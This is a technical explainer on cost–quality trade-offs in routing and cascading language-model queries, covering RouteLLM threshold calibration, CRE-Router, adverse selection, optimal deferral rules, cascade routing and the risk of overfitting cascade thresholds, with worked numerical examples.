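They tried four predictors. One, similarity-weighted ranking, needs no training in advance. For each new query it estimates the two groups' strengths from the past votes, counting a vote on a nearly identical query ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one. Another is matrix factorization, a technique from film and shopping recommendations. It learns a score for how well a model suits a query and turns the difference between two models' scores into a probability. The other two are classifiers, one built on the small model BERT and one on Llama 3 8B.

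Votes are easy to collect and cover open-ended requests that have no single correct answer, but they record only which answer a person preferred. When the router gives the strong model a 30% chance of winning, the weak model's answer may be correct, or both answers may be wrong. Arena users also ask few exam questions, and routers trained on the votes alone did about as well as random choice on MMLU. Ong and colleagues report that adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, made all four routers better than random.

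Prediction costs little. Ong and colleagues estimate $3.32 per million requests for matrix factorization and $39.26 for similarity-weighted ranking, at most 0.4% of what GPT-4 cost to generate the answers. But small models have since become so cheap that similarity-weighted ranking, the slower method, would add noticeably to their cost. A million of the 600-token queries priced earlier cost $260 on Claude Haiku 5.5, so similarity-weighted ranking would add about 15% to the bill for queries that stay on the small model, and matrix factorization about 1%.

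### Choosing RouteLLM's threshold from a sample

In the instructions published with RouteLLM's code by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, the operator first chooses the share of queries that should go to the strong model. A calibration program then scores a sample of queries and finds the threshold that would send that share of the sample to the strong model. In the instructions' example, a 50% share and a sample from Chatbot Arena give a threshold of 0.11593.

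That threshold is the median of the sample's scores. It is well below 0.5 because the router gave half the queries less than a 12% chance of a strong-model win. It is meaningful only relative to the scores that the same router gives to similar queries.

Suppose the router scores ten sample queries 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, and the operator wants to send 40% of traffic to the strong model. The four highest scores start at 0.15, so the operator sets the threshold there. The next week, users ask ten harder questions, which score 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. At the same threshold, eight of the ten go to the strong model. If that model costs 80 times as much as the weak one, the bill nearly doubles.

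The operator can bring the share back to 40% by recalibrating on the new queries, which raises the threshold to 0.24. This takes little work because the program needs only the queries, not answers or grades. But the four queries that scored between 0.16 and 0.22 now go to the weak model, when a week earlier they would have gone to the strong one. Holding the share steady while the queries get harder will usually lower accuracy.

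The procedure doesn't measure accuracy, which, as with a cascade, depends on how often each model is right on the queries it receives. Ong and colleagues' results show that the share of queries sent to the strong model is a poor guide to quality. They measured how many queries had to go to GPT-4 for the router to close half of the quality gap between Mixtral 8x7B, the weak model, and GPT-4. With matrix factorization trained on the same data for both tests, the share was 13.4% on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 38.8% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Sending only 13.4% of the maths problems to GPT-4 would have closed less than half of the gap.

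Changing the models also changes the quality a given threshold produces. Ong and colleagues reused the same routers, without retraining, for other pairs of models. The router sees only the query, so at a given threshold it sends the same queries to the stronger model whichever pair is used. On MT Bench, the matrix factorization router had to send 31.9% of calls to the stronger model to close half the quality gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and 25.8% to do the same for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The gaps also differ in size, so closing half the gap means a different quality for each pair.

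An operator with graded answers can calibrate the threshold for quality directly. For each pair of models, Ding and colleagues used 500 queries to find the threshold that sent the most queries to the small model while lowering the quality score by less than 1%. They then tested the thresholds on new queries from the same collection. Across three pairs of models and three versions of the router, the drop exceeded 1% in four of nine cases, and the largest was 1.6%. They consider this close enough and suggest a stricter limit where it matters. This method is a much better guide to quality than the share of queries sent to each model, but it requires answers from both models to every query in the sample and a way to grade them.

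### Routing first and escalating afterwards

CRE-Router, introduced in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026), first predicts from each query which model should answer it, then checks the answers from the cheaper models. It is designed for organizations that run open models on their own hardware, where a model's cost is the time it occupies a graphics processor.

To set up the first stage, the software clusters the training queries by their embeddings and records each model's error rate and average cost in each cluster. It then assigns each cluster to the model with the lowest error + λ × cost, which is the usual score with its sign reversed. A new query goes to the model assigned to the nearest cluster.

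With so few clusters, changing the cost weight λ can produce only a few different assignments of clusters to models. For example, with two models and three clusters, the cheap model's error rate might be higher than the strong model's by 5, 15 and 30 percentage points. If the cheap model's cost counts as 0 and the strong model's as 1, the clusters move to the cheap model when λ passes 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, so moving λ from 0.16 to 0.29 changes nothing. Moslem and colleagues calculate every switching point exactly, and with nine models and four clusters they found 11 possible assignments. The operator sets a cost budget instead of λ, and the software picks the assignment with the highest training accuracy within that budget.

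In the second stage, a small classifier reads the query, the answer and the answer's length, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is below 0.5, the query goes to the strongest model in the assignment. Queries that went to that model in the first stage skip the check.

Moslem and colleagues tested the system on TeleMath, a set of telecommunications maths problems, with 299 for training and 201 for testing. The budgets were 20 and 25 milliseconds per output token, which apply to the first stage only:

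| System | Accuracy | Time per output token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing only, 20 ms budget | 58.9% | 17.3 ms | 118 s |
| Routing and escalation, 20 ms budget | 64.2% | 19.1 ms | 139 s |
| Routing only, 25 ms budget | 64.7% | 20.4 ms | 182 s |
| Routing and escalation, 25 ms budget | 67.4% | 21.5 ms | 194 s |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, every query | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
| Gemma 4 26B without reasoning, every query | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |

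At the 25 ms budget, the full system matched Qwen3-30B, the strong model it escalates to, while taking 26% less time per token. Escalation added 5.3 points at the tighter budget and 2.7 at the looser one, where the first stage had already sent more queries to capable models.

More of the gain came from escalating at all than from choosing which answers to escalate. At the 20 ms budget, escalating the same number of answers at random would have given 62.5%, and the classifier's 1.7-point advantage over that could be due to chance. Its advantage was larger on the AIME competition problems, where it reached 83.1% against 77.0% for random escalation. But escalating the longest answers first gave 84.1%, so the classifier added little beyond answer length on those problems.

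The choice of cost measure mattered as much as the routing. Gemma 4 26B without reasoning was about as accurate as the full system and more than five times faster because its answers are short, but a budget per token doesn't account for answer length. When Moslem and colleagues instead set a budget of 25 seconds per request, the software assigned three of the four clusters to Gemma 4 26B, and the full system reached 62.3% accuracy at 28.2 seconds per request. Routing alone took 25.8 seconds, already over the budget, because the software had checked the budget against the training queries and the test queries took longer.

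## When raising a threshold improves accuracy and when it does not

Raising a cascade's threshold increases cost whenever it makes more queries escalate, but whether it improves the answers depends on how the two models compare on the small share of queries whose scores lie at the threshold. Operators usually expect both higher cost and better answers, and *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes this as what "generally" happens.

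### The queries at the threshold

Suppose an operator raises the threshold of a two-model cascade from 0.80 to 0.81. The change affects only queries that score at least 0.80 but less than 0.81, which used to keep the cheap model's answer and now go to the expensive model. Say these queries make up 2% of traffic and the cheap model answers 85% of them correctly. If the expensive model answers 90% of them correctly, the cascade's accuracy rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 percentage points. If it answers only 80% correctly, accuracy falls by 0.1 points.

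*Is Escalation Worth It?* gives the general version. Let f(s) be the density of queries at score s, so that a narrow band of scores of width δ holds a share f(s) × δ of the traffic. Among queries with score s, let m_L(s) be the share that the cheap (lower-cost) model answers correctly, and m_H(s) the share that the expensive (higher-cost) model would. The cascade's accuracy at threshold τ is

accuracy = ∫₀^τ m_H(s) f(s) ds + ∫_τ^1 m_L(s) f(s) ds.

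The first integral covers the queries that escalate, and the second covers those that don't. Raising τ adds to the first what it takes from the second, so the rate of change is

d(accuracy)/dτ = (m_H(τ) − m_L(τ)) × f(τ).

If γ(s) is the expensive model's average cost on queries with score s, raising τ changes cost at the rate γ(τ) × f(τ), which is never negative because every call costs something. Accuracy rises only where m_H(τ) is greater than m_L(τ). Neither model's overall accuracy appears in the formula for the change in accuracy.

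Calibration makes this condition easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee that it holds. With a perfectly calibrated score, m_L(τ) equals τ, so accuracy rises only if the expensive model is right on more than a share τ of the queries that score τ. That means more than 60% of them at a threshold of 0.60 and more than 98% at 0.98, so raising the threshold is most likely to reduce accuracy near the top of the scale. To check whether it does, the operator needs graded answers from both models on the same queries, because the cheap model's score doesn't directly measure m_H.

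Real models often meet the condition over most of the range of scores. In the recorded answers of *Is Escalation Worth It?*, the expensive model in a typical pair was more accurate than the cheap one across 87% to 100% of that range, depending on the benchmark.

With three or more models, the same reasoning applies at each threshold, but the comparison is between the current model and the rest of the cascade, which may stop at any later model. The paper also shows that when a budget is spread over several thresholds in the best way, an extra dollar buys the same gain in accuracy at each one. If a dollar instead buys four more correct answers at the first threshold and one at the second, the operator can lower the second threshold to save a dollar, raise the first to spend it, and get three more correct answers at the same cost.

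### A worked example

Consider a cascade whose cheap model costs 1 per query and whose expensive model costs 10. The operator runs both models on 100 support questions and 100 legal questions and grades every answer. The counts below are invented to show what the formula allows.

| Score | Support questions | Cheap model correct | Expensive model correct | Legal questions | Cheap model correct | Expensive model correct |
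|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.8 or more | 30 | 29 | 27 | 60 | 36 | 48 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the cascade escalates the 30 support questions in the lowest band. It gets 21 of those right with the expensive model and 28 + 29 of the others right with the cheap one, for a total of 78. The cost is 100 for the cheap model and 300 for the expensive one. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table:

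| Threshold | Support: correct | Support: cost | Legal: correct | Legal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing escalates) | 66 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 400 | 51 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 800 | 57 | 500 |
| Above 1 (everything escalates) | 82 | 1,100 | 69 | 1,100 |

On the support questions, accuracy rises to 84%, then falls to 82% when the operator spends 300 more. The last step moves the highest-scoring questions to the expensive model, which gets two fewer of them right than the cheap model does. This can happen even though the expensive model is much better overall, because selecting questions with high scores from the cheap model removes most of that model's mistakes but a much smaller share of the expensive model's. The cascade at 0.8 is cheaper and more accurate than the expensive model alone, which costs 1,000 and gets 82 right.

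On the legal questions, accuracy keeps rising as the threshold rises, but a threshold of 0.8 gives 57% accuracy, compared with 84% on the support questions. An operator who tuned the cascade on support questions to reach 80% would miss that target on legal questions by 23 points. No threshold would reach 80% on the legal questions, because the expensive model gets only 69% of them right.

As the threshold rises, the cost of an extra correct answer also increases on support questions but falls on legal questions. On support questions, the first step costs 25 per extra correct answer and the second costs 67. On legal questions, the first step costs 100 per extra correct answer and the next two cost 50 each. Only the support questions show the usual diminishing returns, in which the first escalations are the best value.

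A peak like the one in the support questions also appears in measurements. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades of models that check text for fabricated claims. For three types of error, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sound items and the accuracy on faulty ones) peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of the items to later models, and fell at higher rates. For a fourth type, passing on any items made the results worse. However, these cascades ran the most accurate model first, so later models had less to add than in an ordinary cascade. The study also picked the peaks from 36 combinations of settings on the same items, which probably makes them look a little higher than they are.

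### Adverse selection

The expensive model answers 82% of all the support questions correctly, but only 70% of the 30 that escalate at a threshold of 0.5, because the questions that escalate tend to be harder. Zellinger and Thomson call this effect adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy cover tend to be those most likely to claim.

The effect arises because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2024) used the token probabilities of the smallest of three Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether each of the three would answer MMLU questions correctly. As the small model's confidence fell, all three became less accurate, including the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger models' accuracy fell more slowly, which is why cascades can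 work despite adverse selection.

The strength of the effect probably depends on which models the operator pairs. Zellinger and Thomson measured how similarly pairs of models rank questions by confidence, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On MMLU, τ was 0.21 between the 1B and 405B versions of Llama and 0.57 between the 70B and 405B versions. Models from the same family also agreed more than models from different families. This suggests that an operator might weaken adverse selection by choosing an expensive model from a different developer, although models that agree in confidence don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

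*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* proves a formula that measures both sides of the effect. If e is the share of queries that escalate, and E_L and E_H are the cheap and expensive models' error rates on all queries, then

cascade error = (1 − e) × E_L + e × E_H + Cov(escalated, expensive model wrong) − Cov(escalated, cheap model wrong).

The first two terms give the error rate if the same share of queries escalated at random. A covariance measures how much more often two events happen together than they would if they were unrelated. For example, 30% of support questions escalate at a threshold of 0.5, and the expensive model gets 18% of all support questions wrong. If these were unrelated, 5.4% of questions would both escalate and get a wrong answer from the expensive model. The actual figure is 9%, so the covariance is 3.6 percentage points, which is how much adverse selection adds to the error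 rate. The last term is the reduction in errors from catching the cheap model's mistakes.

| Questions and threshold | Error with random escalation | Added by adverse selection | Removed by catching the cheap model's mistakes | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, 0.5 | 29.2% | 3.6 | 10.8 | 22.0% |
| Support, 0.8 | 22.8% | 2.4 | 9.2 | 16.0% |
| Legal, 0.5 | 48.1% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 49.0% |
| Legal, 0.8 | 42.4% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 43.0% |

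On the legal questions, adverse selection lowers accuracy more than the score raises it, so the cascade does slightly worse than one that escalates at random. The score-based cascade's accuracy still rises with the threshold, because the expensive model is better in every score band.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* argues that the benefit is much larger than the cost in practice, so an operator can judge a cheap model mainly by the last term. A surprising result from its tests supports this. On hard questions from the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was the better first model in a cascade backed by Qwen3 235B because it was better at checking its own answers. The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, with mistakes priced at up to $10,000 each. When response time was ignored, the other cascades generally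 lost to Qwen3 alone once a mistake cost more than $0.10. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its self-checks look better than they were. The paper argues that this effect is small because the grading prompt included the correct answer and the self-check didn't.

To be more accurate than the expensive model alone, a cascade needs to keep some answers that the cheap model gets right and the expensive model would get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades of models that grade work against a rubric and found few such answers. For each set of items graded on an ordered scale, the best cascade kept at most 14 of these answers from a cheap model called Jev. Jev and the larger models also made many of the same mistakes, most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade keeps Jev's most confident verdicts.

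### Comparing a score with random escalation

The covariance formula applies to one threshold at a time. *Is Escalation Worth It?* derives a similar identity for the whole range of thresholds, using the AUROC. Let π_L and π_H be the shares of queries that the cheap and expensive models answer correctly. Then, averaged over every escalation share from 0% to 100%,

gain over random escalation = π_L(1 − π_L)(AUROC_L − ½) − π_H(1 − π_H)(AUROC_H − ½).

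AUROC_L and AUROC_H both use the cheap model's confidence score. AUROC_L, the usual one, measures how well that score separates the queries the cheap model gets right from those it gets wrong, and AUROC_H measures how well it does so for the expensive model's answers.

The proof takes a few steps:

- Give each query a rank ρ between 0 and 1, from the lowest score to the highest. A query with rank ρ escalates whenever the escalation share is above ρ, so over the whole range it escalates 1 − ρ of the time. Under random escalation it would escalate half the time. The score therefore escalates it ½ − ρ more often than chance.
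- Each extra escalation changes the number of correct answers by H − L, where H and L are 1 if the expensive and cheap models are right and 0 if they are wrong. The gain is the average of (H − L)(½ − ρ). Since the average rank is ½, this equals Cov(L, ρ) − Cov(H, ρ).
- For a quantity that is always 0 or 1, the covariance with rank is π(1 − π) times the difference between the average rank of the 1s and that of the 0s. That difference equals AUROC − ½.

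In the worked example, if ties within a band break at random, the identity gives:

| Questions | AUROC for the cheap model's answers | AUROC for the expensive model's answers | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.81 | 0.64 | 4.9 points |
| Legal | 0.63 | 0.68 | −0.45 points |

On the legal questions, the score predicts the cheap model's mistakes better than chance, but it predicts the expensive model's mistakes even better. A score that mostly reflects how hard a query is raises both AUROCs, so a better AUROC for the cheap model doesn't by itself make a better cascade. In the same paper's simulations, the gain over random escalation shrank on all five benchmarks as the score reflected more of the difficulty that the models shared, even though AUROC_L stayed at 0.9.

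The identity is an average, so an operator can't use it to predict the accuracy at a particular threshold. It also compares policies that escalate the same share of queries, and these can differ in cost if the score picks out queries with long answers.

### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

If confidence in the cheap model's answer is an incomplete guide, the natural question is what a cascade should use instead. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for two models. It escalates a query x when

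P(expensive model right on x) − P(cheap model right on x) > c,

where c is the gain in accuracy that the operator requires to justify the extra cost. An ordinary threshold uses only the second probability. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold does just as well as the best rule if ranking queries by the cheap model's chance of being right puts them in the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two models. This is true, for example, if the expensive model is equally likely to be right on every query.

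The support questions pass this test. The expensive model leads by 40 percentage points in the lowest score band and by 15 in the middle one but trails by 7 in the highest, so the lowest-scoring questions are the best ones to escalate. Accuracy still falls when the threshold rises far enough to escalate the highest band. Passing the test means only that accuracy rises to a single peak as the threshold increases, then falls if the expensive model's lead turns negative. An operator can search for that peak fairly easily.

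The legal questions fail the test because the lead is 10 points in the lowest band and 20 in the other two. Suppose a correct answer is worth 80 to the operator. Escalating the lowest band produces one more correct answer, worth 80, at a cost of 100. Escalating the middle band produces additional correct answers worth 480 at a cost of 300, and escalating the highest band produces 960 at a cost of 600. The best policy is to escalate everything except the lowest band, but no threshold can do that because a threshold always escalates the lowest scores first.

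Jitkrittum and colleagues tested image classifiers in three situations where they expected confidence thresholds to fail. In one, the cheap model recognised every kind of object in the ImageNet photo collection, and the expensive model was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog photos and a small fraction of the others. A confidence threshold sent the specialist any photo the cheap model was unsure about, whether or not it showed a dog. A rule that compared the two models' confidence was clearly more accurate. When they trained the expensive model on all the photos, the two rules did about equally well.

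The second situation was label noise, in which some training examples had random labels. Both models did equally badly on the affected classes, and a threshold wasted money by escalating queries that neither could answer. In the third, the training data contained far fewer examples of some classes than the test data did, and the larger model did better on those classes.

Comparing both models' confidence requires running both on every query, which eliminates the savings a cascade is meant to provide. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the cheap model's output whether the expensive model would do better. It beat the confidence threshold in all three situations. But when the specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog photos, its strengths were harder to predict, and the network overfitted its training data. If the expensive model's mistakes are unpredictable,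 the best estimate of its chance of error is the same for every query, and the rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold.

These results apply only broadly to language models, because the classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. But specialized language models are also common, and a cascade that escalates from a general model to one trained for code could go wrong in much the same way.

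### Why a lower cost weight can still reduce accuracy

Learned routers that use a cost weight behave more predictably, at least in theory. They score each model as a − λ × c, where a is its predicted accuracy, c is its listed cost and λ is the weight. Lowering λ never makes the router choose a model with a lower predicted accuracy or a lower listed cost.

To prove this, suppose the router picks model i at a weight of λ₁ and model j at a lower weight of λ₂. Each is the best choice at its own weight, so

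a_i − λ₁c_i ≥ a_j − λ₁c_j and a_j − λ₂c_j ≥ a_i − λ₂c_i.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(c_j − c_i) ≥ 0, so c_j ≥ c_i. The second then gives a_j − a_i ≥ λ₂(c_j − c_i) ≥ 0.

This holds for every query, so it also holds for the averages. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves the cost part of this result also for routers that choose partly at random. The actual cost can still move the other way if the router's estimates of answer length are wrong.

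The proof covers predicted accuracy, and true accuracy can fall. When a query moves from model i to model j,

true gain = predicted gain − (overestimate of j − overestimate of i),

where an overestimate is the predicted accuracy minus the true one. At the weight where the router switches, the predicted gain is exactly λ(c_j − c_i). At a low weight, the router makes switches that it expects to gain very little, and a small error is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

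The tax question from the previous section moves from the medium model to the large one at a weight of about 0.0047, for a predicted gain of 8 points. The question about converting miles moves at about 0.0006, for a predicted gain of 1 point. If the router overrates the large model by 3 points relative to the medium one on both questions, moving the tax question still gains 5 points, but moving the miles question loses 2.

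This can happen even when the router's predictions are right on average. Suppose half the queries are about law and half about code, and the cheap model is right on 88% of each, as the router predicts. The router predicts that the expensive model is right on 95% of the legal queries and 85% of the code queries, but the true figures are 85% and 95%. Its average prediction for the expensive model, 90%, is still correct. As the operator lowers the weight to zero, the router moves the legal queries to the expensive model and keeps the code queries on the cheap one. Predicted accuracy rises from 88% to 91.5%, but true accuracy falls to 86.5%, which is lower than using only the cheap model (88%) or only the expensive one (90%).

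Raising the threshold never lowers true average accuracy if the predictions are right on average within each group of queries that get the same set of predictions. This is a much stronger requirement than being right on average over all traffic, and an operator can check it only by grading several models' answers within each group.

A learned router that uses a threshold to choose between two models, such as RouteLLM, follows the same formula as a two-model cascade. The sign is reversed because a higher threshold sends fewer queries to the stronger model. Raising the threshold lowers accuracy if the stronger model is better on queries that score at the threshold, and raises accuracy if the weaker model is better on them.

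### The optimal rule and cascade routing

Dekoninck and colleagues show that, if the estimates are correct, choosing the model with the highest predicted quality minus weighted cost for each query gives the highest possible average quality for a given average cost. Choosing the highest score for every query also maximizes the average of quality − λ × cost. If this policy spends exactly the budget, no other policy can achieve higher average quality within the budget, because a policy that did would have an average score above the maximum.

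Spending exactly the budget sometimes requires choosing between models at random. In one example, two models cost 0.9 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 on general questions, so a cost weight of 1 leaves them tied. Always picking the cheaper model might leave money unspent, and always picking the other might exceed the budget. The router therefore picks the cheaper one with a fixed probability, here 70%.

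For cascades, Dekoninck and colleagues replace the threshold with a new calculation after each answer. The cascade compares stopping now with continuing to each later model, scoring each option by its estimated quality minus its weighted total cost. It updates the quality estimates using the answers so far. In their example, the first model has answered with 30% confidence at a cost of 1, and the second has an estimated quality of 0.6 and would cost 2 more. With a cost weight of 1, stopping scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and continuing scores 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so the cascade stops. With a weight of 0.1, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so it continues. The rule is optimal only when the current estimates are treated as fixed, because it doesn't allow for what later answers might reveal.

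They also prove when an ordinary threshold is equivalent to this rule. Essentially, each later model's estimated cost and quality must be the same for every query. This is close to the condition that Jitkrittum and colleagues found sufficient, which is that the expensive model is equally likely to be right on every query. Adverse selection is evidence that real models don't meet this condition.

Their third method, cascade routing, combines the two approaches. It can start with any model, skip models, and return to a cheaper one if an expensive model answers poorly. At each step it considers every set of models it could run and rules out any set in which a model adds too little quality to justify its cost.

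Dekoninck and colleagues tested all these methods and scored each by the area under its cost–quality curve, which is roughly its average accuracy across budgets. The baseline mixes single models at random. On RouterBench, they created quality estimates by adding random noise to the true grades, to control how good the estimates were.

| Test | Baseline | Learned router | Threshold cascade | New cascade | Cascade routing |
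|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, 11 models, low noise | 70.5 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
| RouterBench, 11 models, high noise | 70.5 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| SWE-Bench, 10 systems | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 models, multiple choice | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 models, written reasoning | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

Every method beat the baseline on RouterBench by a wide margin when the estimates were good. When they were poor, both cascades did slightly worse than mixing models at random, and cascade routing kept less than a quarter of its advantage.

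SWE-Bench is a set of real software bugs to fix. The benchmark's own tests scored each fix, so there was no uncertainty about whether it worked. The threshold cascade still did badly. Because every score was 0 or 1, its threshold had only two useful settings, which were to accept everything or to accept only correct fixes. The new cascade could also stop when a further attempt looked unlikely to be worth its cost.

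The last two rows are closest to ordinary use because their quality estimates came from token probabilities instead of the true grades. In those rows, cascade routing beat the baseline by only 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.8 on written reasoning.

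## Experiments that tune cascade thresholds on recorded answers

The effect of raising a threshold depends on how two models compare on the queries that score near it. Researchers can measure the effect by replaying a cascade on recorded answers. They usually choose the threshold on some of the queries, the calibration set, and measure accuracy on the rest, the test set, because a threshold can suit the calibration queries by luck.

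### What a tuned cascade gains

*Is Escalation Worth It?*, by Dylan Bouchard, reports the broadest of these experiments. Bouchard used eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and five benchmarks: MMLU, TriviaQA, MATH, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Bouchard also used nine scores for deciding when to escalate, calculating five from token probabilities and producing four with small predictors trained on graded answers.

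Bouchard randomly split each benchmark into calibration and test halves 50 times. For each of 500 budgets, a program searched every sequence of models and every useful threshold, and kept the most accurate cascade on the calibration half. Bouchard measured that cascade on the test half. Averaged over the budgets, two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the score. The gains were largest on SimpleQA, at 6.2 to 8.2 points.

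These figures overstate what the scores contribute. Suppose two models cost 1 and 10 per query and the budget is 6. An operator who must pick one model can spend only 1, but a cascade can spend nearly all 6. For the score that Bouchard analysed in most detail, the cascades outspent the single models by 35% to 60% of the budget, so some of their advantage came from the extra spending.

A stricter measure is the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation shares. This gain ranged from 0.03 to 3.2 points for the seven scores that estimate confidence. It was 2.3 to 3.2 points on TriviaQA but only 0.3 to 0.4 on MATH.

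### Why longer cascades rarely did better

Bouchard also let the program use up to three, four or five models. Across nine scores and five benchmarks, this gave 135 comparisons with two-model cascades. Raising the limit did not improve test accuracy in 118 of them, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

A longer limit on cascade length can never look worse on the calibration half, because the program can still pick a shorter cascade. But it also adds many candidates, some of which fit the calibration queries by luck. With 1,000 calibration queries, a pair of models has up to about 1,000 useful thresholds, and a sequence of three models has up to about a million combinations of two thresholds. Eight models form 28 pairs and 56 triples, so the program chooses among roughly 28,000 two-model cascades or 56 million three-model ones.

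For example, suppose ten cascades are each right on 88% of queries in the long run, and an operator tests each one on a different set of 100 queries. The best of the ten will typically look about 93% accurate, but if the operator picks it, it will still be right on only 88% of queries in the long run.

In Bouchard's data, the apparent advantage of a third model shrank as the calibration set grew. With a tenth of the calibration queries (100 or fewer), a third model added 0.26 to 1.30 points on those queries. With all of them, it added 0.01 to 0.45 points. On the test half, using the full calibration set, the difference was between −0.10 and +0.05 points. The worst result came from a score trained to predict, from the text of the query and answer, how much escalating would help. With that score, allowing five models instead of two lowered accuracy on SimpleQA by 4.5 points.

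Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because a third model had little to add. When Bouchard chose and graded cascades on the same queries, so that overfitting could only help, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. On four of the five benchmarks, it added more than half a point at fewer than 1% of budgets. A third model helped more with simulated confidence scores that had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. It added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks, but the gain disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected how hard a query was for every model.

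Overfitting is a much smaller problem when there is only one threshold to choose. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Tyler Burleigh of Khan Academy tested cascades on 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a student's explanation of a maths problem met a scoring criterion. Burleigh picked each threshold on four fifths of the decisions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set once. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with human scorers was within 0.002 of the figure from choosing and testing on all the data. The decisions came from only four maths problems, and every fifth included all four, so the check shows that the thresholds work for new students but not whether they work for new problems.

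### Choosing thresholds from few graded answers

Operators often have far fewer graded answers than these studies did. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) notes that cascade thresholds usually come from small samples, and that this causes SUPG, an earlier method for setting them, to miss its quality target frequently in some cases.

Zellinger and Thomson tried to get more from a small sample by fitting a probability model to the scores and calculating the best thresholds from it. The model has three parts:

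- A curve for each language model describes how often each calibrated confidence score occurs, with separate allowance for answers at the very top and bottom of the range.
- A copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions into one, describes how strongly neighbouring models' scores move together. It needs a single number, θ = 1/(1 − τ), where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of scores.
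- A simplifying assumption says that each model's confidence depends on the previous model's confidence but on nothing earlier in the cascade.

Since a calibrated score is itself an estimate of the chance of being right, the fitted model predicts accuracy at any threshold. For two models,

accuracy = P(accept) × average confidence of accepted answers + P(escalate) × average confidence of the expensive model on escalated queries.

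The cascade's cost has a similar formula. An optimiser then finds the thresholds that minimise error rate + λ × cost for a chosen cost weight λ.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) states that "no analytical relationship maps a target error rate onto a threshold", which is true of a threshold on its own. Zellinger and Thomson do supply such a relationship, but an operator must fit it to graded answers from the workload in question before using it to predict error rates.

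They tested 26 cascades of two to five Llama models on six benchmarks, with about 300 graded queries each for fitting. They compared their method with a grid search, which tried 40 values for each threshold (2.56 million combinations for five models), and with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They judged each method by the area under its curve of error against cost, where lower is better.

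| Graded queries for fitting | Cascades | Reduction in area against Bayesian optimisation | Reduction in area against grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | Three or more models | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 30 or fewer | Three or more models | 10.2% | 5.6% |

These are relative reductions. With about 300 graded queries, the area averaged over all 26 cascades was 0.309 for the probability model and 0.313 for Bayesian optimisation. With 30 or fewer graded queries, the probability model beat both Bayesian optimisation and grid search on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where grid search did best.

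The small samples were also better than most operators would get, because Zellinger and Thomson drew them in pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each model. An operator who grades 30 random answers from a model that is right 95% of the time should expect only one or two wrong ones, which is very little data for fitting a curve.

The methods performed about equally well on two-model cascades, for which Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying thresholds one by one. Their own method therefore helps most with long cascades, which rarely beat a well-tuned two-model cascade in Bouchard's results.

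### How often a higher threshold lowers accuracy

The most direct evidence on non-monotonicity in these studies is Bouchard's finding that the expensive model in a typical pair was more accurate than the cheap one over 87% to 100% of the score range. Raising the threshold would lower accuracy over the remaining range, which is at most 13% of the total.

The 13% is a share of the score range, and queries aren't spread evenly across that range. Token probabilities cluster near 1, so if the harmful part of the range is at the top, it could contain much more than 13% of the queries. The figure also comes from smoothed curves, which can hide small dips.

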